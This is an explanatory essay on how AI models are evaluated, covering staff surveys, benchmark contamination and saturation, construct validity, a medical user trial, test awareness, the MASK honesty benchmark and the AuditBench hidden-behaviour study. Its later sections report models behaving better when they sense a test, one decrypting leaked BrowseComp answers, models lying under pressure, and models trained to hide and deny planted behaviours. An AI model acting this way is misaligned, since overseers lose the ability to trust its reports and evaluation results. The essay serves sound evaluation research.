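Impressions also affect decisions about safety. Under its policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic has to judge whether each new model could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. It used to rely on automated research tasks, since a model that failed them clearly couldn't do either. By early 2026 its models were passing these tasks, but passing didn't prove that a model could do either. In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company was relying on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions".

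The *System Card* that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 describes a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as happened with the previous model, but it held no such discussions this time.

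The discussions about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, were a weak point in that survey. Five of the 16 people surveyed did not initially say the model was unlikely to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

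METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the respondents, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But it was concerned that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested a higher risk. If three people understood the question as easier than intended and three others as harder, following up with only the first three would correct the answers that overstated the risk but not those that understated it.

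The survey's wording also had problems. Its most sceptical answer covered any probability below 50%, which is far too broad to show that a risk is very low. One heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see", which could have led people towards a reassuring answer. METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, partly because of its own experiment with developers. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but relied on other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

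A survey with fixed questions can still be a poor measure if the answer options are too coarse or only some people get a second chance to answer. Anthropic avoided the second problem with Mythos Preview by not following up with anyone, but it told readers which way it expected the answers to move.

Anthropic based its decision mainly on its staff's extensive use of Mythos Preview rather than on the survey. The model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement after talking with employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic calls the judgement informed but says its basis is hard to convey. It resembles a vibe test by people with months of experience and realistic tasks. That is much better than an hour of chat, but outsiders still can't check how the officer weighed the evidence.

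Readers can check some of Anthropic's examples of Mythos Preview's weaknesses. In one, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model wrote, some of them after asking it to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments after finishing a task, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic picked these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how common such failures are. But they are good reasons not to trust the model with a researcher's job, and a test that records only the best score could miss both.

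An external test of an early version of the model supports the staff's view. Testers gave the model an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. But it was poor at judging the quality of its own ideas and drew overconfident conclusions. Staff had also named taste and verification among the model's weaknesses in the survey.

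The staff's favourable impressions were less accurate. In the first weeks of use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had only carried out a person's plan. Anthropic admits that it followed up only on positive claims, so its investigation doesn't show whether staff also overlooked some of the model's achievements. Technical staff also reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but this figure is self-reported and open to the same doubts as METR's survey.

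### Impressions in the system card

The Mythos Preview card was the first from Anthropic to include a section called "Impressions", with staff observations and striking outputs from the model. For example, users found the model less deferential than its predecessors and noticed that it tried to end conversations early. Anthropic says readers should treat this material as illustration and not weigh it against the formal evaluations.

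A similar pattern appeared in a separate experiment. Researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other in 200 conversations, and 55% ended in circular discussion of why the copies couldn't finish. This is evidence that the staff had noticed a real habit, but the 55% is a poor measure of how often an ordinary user would notice it, because models don't normally talk to copies of themselves.

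Someone who judged Mythos Preview only by conversation would probably have underestimated it. Early testers were impressed when they gave it a programming task and left it to work for hours. When people worked with it interactively, the benefits were less clear, and some found it too slow.

The approach had changed somewhat by September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, has no section on a staff survey or on impressions. Everyday use by staff is still the "most significant factor" in deciding whether the model could replace researchers, but the card also includes results from CoBench, a test based on real problems that Anthropic's engineers had to solve. The model receives the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to identify the cause of a problem. Another model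 grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower on CoBench than Claude Opus 5, although staff thought it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that the lower score may be an artefact of the test, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 tended to investigate more briefly. That may be right, but stopping an investigation too soon could also be a real weakness that staff missed. A blind trial of both models on new problems would be better evidence than either the score or the staff's impression.

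Outside evaluators also depend partly on staff knowledge. In September, before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on one strong test result, a questionnaire that Anthropic had filled in, and an interview with a researcher.

### Fit with one's own work

The best defence of vibe testing is that its purpose may differ from that of most benchmarks. Someone choosing a model for their own work doesn't need to know its average performance across thousands of other people's tasks. Trying the model on last week's work is an informal version of the work-sample tests used in hiring, which predict job performance reasonably well. The user is also the best judge of some questions. For example, no benchmark can show that a student is wrong to find a long explanation easier to follow than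 a short one.

That defence applies only to qualities the user can see. The developers in METR's study were working on their own projects and still misjudged whether AI saved them time. Most of the vibe testers in Itzhak's survey said they judged correctness, which isn't a matter of taste. Users can tell immediately whether an answer is clear, but they may not discover a mistake in it until weeks later, if at all.

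Models may become harder to judge informally as they improve. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos Preview made fewer obvious mistakes than earlier models, but that its remaining mistakes were subtler and took longer to find. Several engineers said their work was now limited mainly by their own ability to check what the model had done. Users can still learn from a quick trial whether they like working with such a model, but the trial becomes a worse way to find out how often the model is wrong.

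## When do standardized tests give the wrong answer?

Hiring researchers have compared interview scores with later job performance for tens of thousands of people, and found correlations of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. No published study seems to report the equivalent for language models, a correlation across many models between benchmark scores and results at work. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) concludes that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the real outcomes they are supposed to represent.

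### The missing validity coefficient

Part of the problem is that there are so few models that a study can rarely include more than a few dozen. If the test scores of 23 models correlate with a criterion at 0.40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.70, so the test could have no predictive value or could predict better than any method used in hiring. The real uncertainty is even greater, because models from the same company share much of their design and training data and so aren't independent cases.

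Measures of actual performance to check a test against are also scarce. A supervisor can rate an employee after a year, but a model does thousands of different jobs for users who seldom record how well it did, and its developer may replace it within a year.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) comes closest to a validity study. Gevers and Daelemans gave 23 models four well-known tests of common sense, including WinoGrande, in which a model must work out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. They then checked whether the scores predicted performance on eight other tasks that should also need common sense, such as recognizing sarcasm or tracking a character's false beliefs.

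WinoGrande scores had a correlation of 0.88 with performance on the false-belief task. But for four of the eight tasks, no test had a statistically significant positive correlation with performance. On average, a model's rank among the 23 models differed by six places between a test and a task. If the two rankings were unrelated, the average difference would be 7.7 places.

Some of the correlations may also reflect general ability rather than common sense. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for each model's size, family and scores on three unrelated tests, no correlation remained statistically significant, though 23 models are too few to rule out a real one. The common-sense scores still helped to predict how models from an unfamiliar family would do on two tasks. Adding them raised the share of variation explained from 0% to 48% for false beliefs and from 4% to 45% for judging whether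 a story is physically possible.

Gevers and Daelemans also tried versions of the four tests whose designers had removed or reworded flawed questions. These repaired versions predicted performance on the eight tasks no better than the originals. The reworded WinoGrande did much worse at predicting performance on false beliefs, with a correlation of only 0.35. Repairing a test may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it doesn't automatically improve validity.

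The models in this study were fairly small and are now old, and the criterion was a set of short multiple-choice tasks. The study therefore measures how well one test predicts another, not how well a test predicts performance at work. Free conversation makes the shortage of criterion data worse, because a tester who doesn't write down a prediction leaves nothing to compare with later results.

### Leaked answers

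*Contamination* occurs when a test's questions or answers reach the model, either in its training data or during the test. The model may then score well because it has seen the answers, much as a job applicant might do well because a friend passed on the interview questions.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the launch figures for OpenAI's model of that name, describes a possible case. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting flaws in software, but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. People have written publicly about many old flaws, so Astra may have learned about them in training. The new flaws could also be harder to exploit, and without a comparison of difficulty we can't say how much of the 61-point drop is due to memory.

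A model with internet access can also find answers while it takes the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this problem in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. The test's answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, so they could appear in a model's search results. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

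Test designers can check for contamination by keeping some problems or solutions private. This check is important for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, because OpenAI funded it and has access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has every problem in the three easier tiers but not every solution. In those tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4, the hardest, Epoch AI also withholds some of the problems, and the model solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the check gave no clear sign of contamination, but it could have missed a modest effect because so few problems were held back.

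Free conversation largely avoids contamination if the tester makes up new questions. A favourite question loses this advantage once it becomes famous, because developers could train a model to answer it, as with Simon Willison's request for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle.

### Tests that become too easy

A test is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% overall on FrontierMath Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% and described the tier as saturated. The wiki systems-analysis.ru lists 43 Tier 4 problems in the version released in June, but two are public and don't count towards the main score. Astra's exact score of 97.6% therefore corresponds to 40 of 41 problems. With so few problems, a model that could solve 97% of such problems and one that could solve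 99% would differ by less than one problem on average.

Saturation also makes estimates less precise. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail, and for many of those it had only guessed how long a person would take. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less.

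Longer tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

METR added longer tasks in November 2026, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. As models improve, METR needs longer tasks and more hours of skilled human work for comparison, and more of the models' remaining weaknesses are in work that computers cannot mark.

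An hour of chat stops distinguishing between strong models sooner than a good test suite does. A tester can make the next question harder immediately, which the designers of a suite can't, but nobody can assign a week's work and check the result in an hour.

### Tests that don't measure what their names suggest

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark with low construct validity may be poor evidence of reasoning ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences to examine how researchers establish construct validity for language-model benchmarks. It calls for better practice and warns that research and policy can be misdirected when tasks poorly represent the abilities they are meant to measure.

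One way to check construct validity, or whether a test measures the concept it is meant to measure, is to see whether tests of the same concept correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other concepts. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) did this for 56 benchmarks and 53 models. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar format or task structure correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept, so a score may partly reflect a benchmark's format or structure.

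Gevers and Daelemans also found that, across all their comparisons, tests of social and physical common sense correlated less strongly with tasks of the matching kind than with tasks of the other kind. One would expect the opposite. So a test's name may be a poor guide to which tasks its scores predict, even when the scores contain useful information.

A tester who decides after forty answers in free conversation that a model "reasons well" is also drawing a broad conclusion from a narrow sample. The problem is harder to detect than with a benchmark, because a sceptic can read the benchmark's questions. But conversation may reveal qualities that nobody wrote a test for, as with GPT-4o's flattery.

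### Right answers that don't reach the patient

Even a good measure of what a model knows may not predict how much it helps people. Language models now do extremely well on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether members of the public make better medical decisions with a model's help.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a young man who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient might have.

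The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses, at most two per person.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
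|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the same models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which corresponds to a rate of about 48%, compared with 34% for people using a model.

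Participants often gave the models incomplete information, then left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final answers were only slightly better, with 39% of the conditions correct.

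The models also made mistakes. When two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

To see whether a benchmark would have predicted these problems, Bean and colleagues selected 236 exam-style questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard medical test. For each scenario, they compared each model's accuracy on the related questions with how well people using that model handled the scenario. They describe the two as "largely uncorrelated". In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

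This is the closest thing here to a correlation between benchmark scores and results with real users, but the 30 data points come from only three models and ten scenarios. They indicate that exam scores were a poor guide to which scenarios people would get wrong. Three models are too few to establish whether exam scores can rank models. Each scenario also had only about 24 questions if they were evenly divided, so chance errors in the scores would have hidden part of any real correlation.

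Having another model play the patient is cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues ran 300 conversations this way, ten for every combination of model and scenario. The simulated patients did better than real people and were much too consistent, choosing the best course of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations. When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on a scenario, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better at choosing what to do, and no better at naming a condition. If a simulated patient reads the whole scenario and writes clearly, the test leaves out the difficulty that the researchers wanted to measure.

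The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions or give clearer advice. The participants were also imagining an illness, without a real patient's pain or worry. But the gap between what a model can answer and what a user gets from it isn't specific to one generation of models, and only a new trial can show whether it has narrowed.

A doctor who chatted with these models would probably have missed the problem too, because a doctor knows which symptoms to mention. Bean and colleagues revealed it with a tightly structured experiment on ordinary users. They kept the fixed scenarios and scoring rules of a benchmark, but measured the users' decisions instead of the model's knowledge.

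### Marking the wrong thing

A scoring rule can count bad work as good. SWE-bench gives models real software problems and runs automatic tests on their solutions. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the software's maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed, for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. A solution can therefore pass the tests without being fit to use. This doesn't mean that models are half as good as their scores suggest, because maintainers also reject plenty of human work.

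METR has found the same problem with its own measurements. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. It also calls its tasks much "cleaner" than most paid work.

The choice of scoring method can change which model comes first. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives two scores for each model on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. One is a percentage from a rubric, and the other is an Elo rating, a type of score based on head-to-head comparisons.

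| Model | Rubric score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks fourth by rubric and first by Elo. The rubric puts it just behind Gemini 4 Carbon, but its Elo lead of 189 points means it should win about 75% of comparisons between the two. The rubric may leave out something that matters, or the comparisons may reward something that shouldn't count, such as a polished appearance. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

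A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its earlier reasoning between steps. The standard software tests every model under the same conditions, but the other gives a better idea of what Astra can do. Anyone comparing scores needs to know which software the tester used.

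Some work has no answer key. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR can assess such abilities only through expert judgement, which is slow and less reliable than automated scoring.

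Free conversation has an advantage here because someone who reads the whole answer can notice faults that an automatic test misses. But fluent writing may sway the reader, who may also never run any code in the answer. Experts who mark complete pieces of work against a written rubric keep much of that advantage while applying the same standard to every model.

### How 97.6% and 21% can both be right

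A high score on one test can suggest that a model is more generally capable than it is. OpenAI's Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's table from November 2026. The index measures how often people judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but it reports nearly the same score, 21.3%, for its own Opus 5.5.

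The two tests involve very different work. A FrontierMath problem is hard, but it includes all the information the model needs and has a definite answer. A freelance project may come with a vague brief and several files and require dozens of small decisions, and one obvious mistake can make the whole result unacceptable. Suppose a project has 20 parts that must all be right, and a model gets each part right 92.5% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will complete only about 21% of such projects.

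Training probably adds to the contrast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly concern programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these fields automatically, so they can easily reward a model for correct ones during training. It is much harder to reward a model for producing a video or a floor plan that a client would accept.

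Both scores can be right without either being a measure of general ability. The Remote Labor Index is closer to a work sample in hiring, so it is the better guide for someone who wants to hand over whole projects, while FrontierMath is more useful to someone with a hard mathematics problem.

The difference between two scores can also be a poor measure of the difference in capability. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, about twice Astra's score, but that doesn't make it twice as capable. In the example with 20 parts, raising the success rate on each part from 92.5% to 95.7% would double the share of finished projects. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more generally that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another.

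A free conversation could easily make a tester's impression of a model less accurate. A tester who watches a model solve a very hard problem may expect it to manage an ordinary project, but a conversation rarely includes a project that would test this. Giving the model a complete piece of real work would be fairer, but that would be a work sample rather than a free conversation.

### Models that recognize the test

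*Test awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being evaluated rather than used for real work. The evidence is mixed on the obvious worry, that models behave better when they think someone is watching.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The models had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests, so a test score alone would have made them look less safe than they were in real use.

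The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have affected their results more than knowing they were being tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test measured. In an experiment, telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose changed its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose changed them in the other. For example, a model that thinks it is taking a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in real use.

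Other results fit the more familiar fear that models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which a model misbehaved moderately more often after researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that added a line telling models they were in a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took far fewer forbidden shortcuts, while Fable 5.1 hardly changed.

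Test awareness also seems to be getting more common. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports Anthropic's finding that test awareness influenced a real choice in roughly two fifths of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with about a third for other recent models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the safety results for test awareness.

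Free conversation doesn't reliably avoid the problem. Anthropic's figures come from automated audits, which are long conversations with an investigator agent. A person who invents a strange dilemma to see how a model reacts may just as easily make it obvious that the model is being tested. Ordinary users with real work are less likely to do so, and a developer can compare their conversations with its test results, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

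## Can questioning a model reveal whether it is honest?

Suppose an airline's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a ticket is refundable. The underlying model may have had the rules wrong. It may have had them right but said otherwise because it was instructed to close the sale. Or it may have a lasting tendency to put sales before customers, which it would deny if asked. A tester therefore has to find out whether the statement is false, whether the model itself holds it to be false, and whether the model is hiding a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain situations.

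The airline's rulebook shows that the statement is false, but not whether the model lied. Yet developers often present tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, as Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *The MASK Benchmark*. A more knowledgeable model does better on such tests even if it is just as willing to lie.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made so that the listener will accept it. Whether language models believe anything in the human sense is disputed, so they define belief by behaviour. A model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie, provided that it keeps giving that answer and that its answers to related questions fit. For a ticket that isn't refundable, there are four possibilities:

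| Answer to a neutral question | Answer to the customer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Not refundable | Not refundable | The model was right and honest |
| Not refundable | Refundable | The model lied |
| Refundable | Refundable | The model made an honest mistake |
| Refundable | Not refundable | The model lied but happened to say something true |

The customer sees only the middle column, where a lie and an honest mistake look identical. Asking again in the same conversation doesn't help. A model that lied may repeat the lie because it still has the instructions to close the sale, and a model that made a mistake may change its answer just because someone questioned it.

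A model's confident manner also doesn't show that it is honest. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three models to give wrong answers. The models then rated, from 0 to 1, how likely each answer was to be true and how confident they were in defending it. Their average ratings were between 0.05 and 0.12 for truth but between 0.21 and 0.52 for confidence. A model's stated confidence in an answer can therefore exceed its belief in it, though these models were told to lie, and other lies may look different.

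### Asking under neutral conditions, then under pressure

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests a model both with and without pressure. Each of its 1,500 test cases concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A human-written *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to say something false about the claim, perhaps in a press statement or grant proposal. Separately, the model answers a plain question about the claim three times and, for yes-or-no claims, two related questions.

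Another model works out what each answer asserts, and a program compares the results. If the plain answers conflict, the tested model has no stable belief and the test doesn't count a lie. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 cases by hand, and their labels matched the automatic procedure's in 86.4% of them.

The method resembles the strategic use of evidence, in which an interviewer holds back a known fact. Here the fact is the answer the model gave without pressure, which it can't see when it is questioned under pressure. Evaluators can get that answer from a second copy of the model that has no reason to lie, which a detective can't do with a suspect.

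Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Lie rates for ten of the best known ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These figures imply that accuracy and honesty had a correlation between about −0.9 and −0.1, so an accuracy test would have been a misleading guide to which models lied least.

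Training seems to affect honesty more than size does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment with the same design, in which models from different families differed widely in honesty despite having similar size and accuracy.

Some models now score much higher, up to about 96% on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private test cases. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, scored 95%, while an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from the same year scored 56%. On the public test cases, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card from April 2026.

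A score of 96% means that the model didn't lie in 96% of cases. Those cases include evasive answers and ones in which the model had no stable belief, so a model that refused to answer anything would score 100%. Scale Labs says these two groups make up roughly 25% to 35% of all cases. If they make up 30% for a model that scores 96%, the model was openly honest in only 66% of cases.

MASK's labels for individual answers are also unreliable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compared them with the judgments of another model that read each whole transcript, and found low agreement. That model often found lies in transcripts that MASK had labelled honest. One possible reason is that MASK checks only one claim per case. In one case, the claim is that a church's staff know about rodents in the building, and a reply could be honest about that but lie about something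 else. Such errors matter less when comparing models, as long as they affect all the models about equally.

### Which kind of honesty?

Anthropic reported a lower MASK score for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, than for the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The model was more likely to follow instructions to write claims it had called false, for example that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it identified the claims as false, but it still wrote them, partly because it considered them "low-harm".

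In about 4,100 investigations, Anthropic's automated audit found the same model somewhat more honest with users than earlier models. It was less sycophantic and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. The results don't conflict, because writing a false story on request is different from misleading the person who made the request. The audit is more relevant to a company that relies on a model's reports about its own work, and MASK is more relevant to one worried about disinformation.

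Role-play makes it even harder to say what counts as a lie. An actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying, and a model that adopts a character may not be either. MASK tries to exclude obvious fiction, but it builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios rather than checking for it in each answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers from the model in its usual role as a helpful assistant, keeps only the questions the model gets right, and counts any later contradiction as a lie, even if the model is playing a character. This makes the labels clear, but it assumes that the assistant's view is the model's real one.

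MASK also measures how often a model lies under pressure, not how well it can lie. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won a game as an impostor who has to deceive the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores but won about as often as the average model. With only 12 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.58 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate link. But a high honesty score doesn't guarantee that a model would be bad at deceiving people if it tried.

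### Searching for a hidden disposition

MASK works because the tester knows which claim to check, whereas someone looking for a hidden disposition has to guess what it might be. To measure how well different methods uncover hidden behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model and then trained the model not to admit to it. Each behaviour appears in four models, each trained in a different way.

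Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others are much easier to miss. One kind of model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the models. It could set a model's instructions and send it messages over any number of turns. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checked whether any was right. The investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

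| What the investigator had | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from 106 standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat and an unusual way of prompting, which it had to use by itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and the same ways of prompting, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |

An investigator that is free to choose its questions, even an AI one, doesn't necessarily use that freedom well. The AI investigator had three unusual ways of prompting the model: writing the first words of the model's answer, having it write the user's next message, and having it continue a plain text outside any conversation. None of them helped when the investigator had to use them by itself. In two thirds of the runs in which it could have had the model continue a text, it never tried. Results improved only when a helper model wrote a varied set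 of prompts and collected all the answers.

The models that favour Anthropic's researchers show why variety helps. The investigator rarely discovered this behaviour by chatting, because it had little reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the helper had the models write users' messages, the models invented users who said they worked there. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one model and 14 of 16 with another.

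The transcripts from standard scenarios came from Petri, and their effect depended heavily on the behaviour. With them, the investigator discovered in 41 of 64 runs that a model deferred to users even when they were wrong, compared with 17 when it only chatted. But it discovered in only 37 of 64 runs with the transcripts that a model withheld information to protect animals, compared with 60 when it only chatted. Over these two behaviours, it succeeded 78 times with the transcripts and 77 times without them, so the totals alone make the two methods look equivalent, although each found things the other missed.

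Reading the transcripts seems to have changed what the investigator did next. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as much as in ordinary runs. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the transcripts that almost never came up in ordinary runs, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. This somewhat resembles Dana and colleagues' experiment, in which students' predictions got worse when an interview distracted them from better evidence.

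Petri's default scenarios mostly concern serious sabotage, and nobody wrote them to find a model that avoids giving out meat recipes, so the result isn't a fair test of standard scenarios in general. Scenarios written for a wider range of behaviours might have done much better.

### What AuditBench leaves open

AuditBench doesn't penalize wrong guesses. An investigator could make nine false accusations and one correct one, and the run would count as a success. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. Some of the guesses counted as wrong may have been right, since the researchers didn't remove faults that the models already had.

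The advantage of tools over ordinary chat also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. It was greatest for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, with the best tool succeeding in up to 87% of runs. For models that learned from example conversations and were trained more strongly against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of model is more like one that has developed a bad disposition by accident.

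All the main results come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, which was already old in 2026. The questioner was an AI. A skilled person might ask better questions, but would be unlikely to do so 896 times. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which three of four human teams, using a range of auditing tools, found a planted objective. That sample is too small to compare people with the investigator agent.

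These models may not have been lying when they denied their behaviour. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of models with planted behaviours and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. A model may have learned to flatter people, and separately learned to say that it doesn't, without believing that the statement is false. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that their models were aware of their behaviours because they readily admitted to them before being trained not to confess. That is some evidence, but many of the models were trained on documents describing these behaviours and might have been repeating what the documents said.

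### An indirect question

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models and looked for the hidden belief in their written reasoning. Some of the models assume that the user is a woman. If the user asks them directly, they reply that they have no information about the user's gender. But when the user asks them to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, they write *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending.

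In new situations like this one, the models acted on the planted assumption 60% of the time in one version and 78% in a newer one, so a tester who relied on a single translation could easily miss it. The tester also has to suspect that gender is what the model is hiding, which the investigator in AuditBench had to work out.

Automatic lie detectors can't yet replace such questions. Cooney and colleagues tested four of them, including one that asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads its internal activity as it answers yes or no. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of lies and the percentage of honest statements that a detector identifies correctly. People score 54% when judging whether other people are lying.

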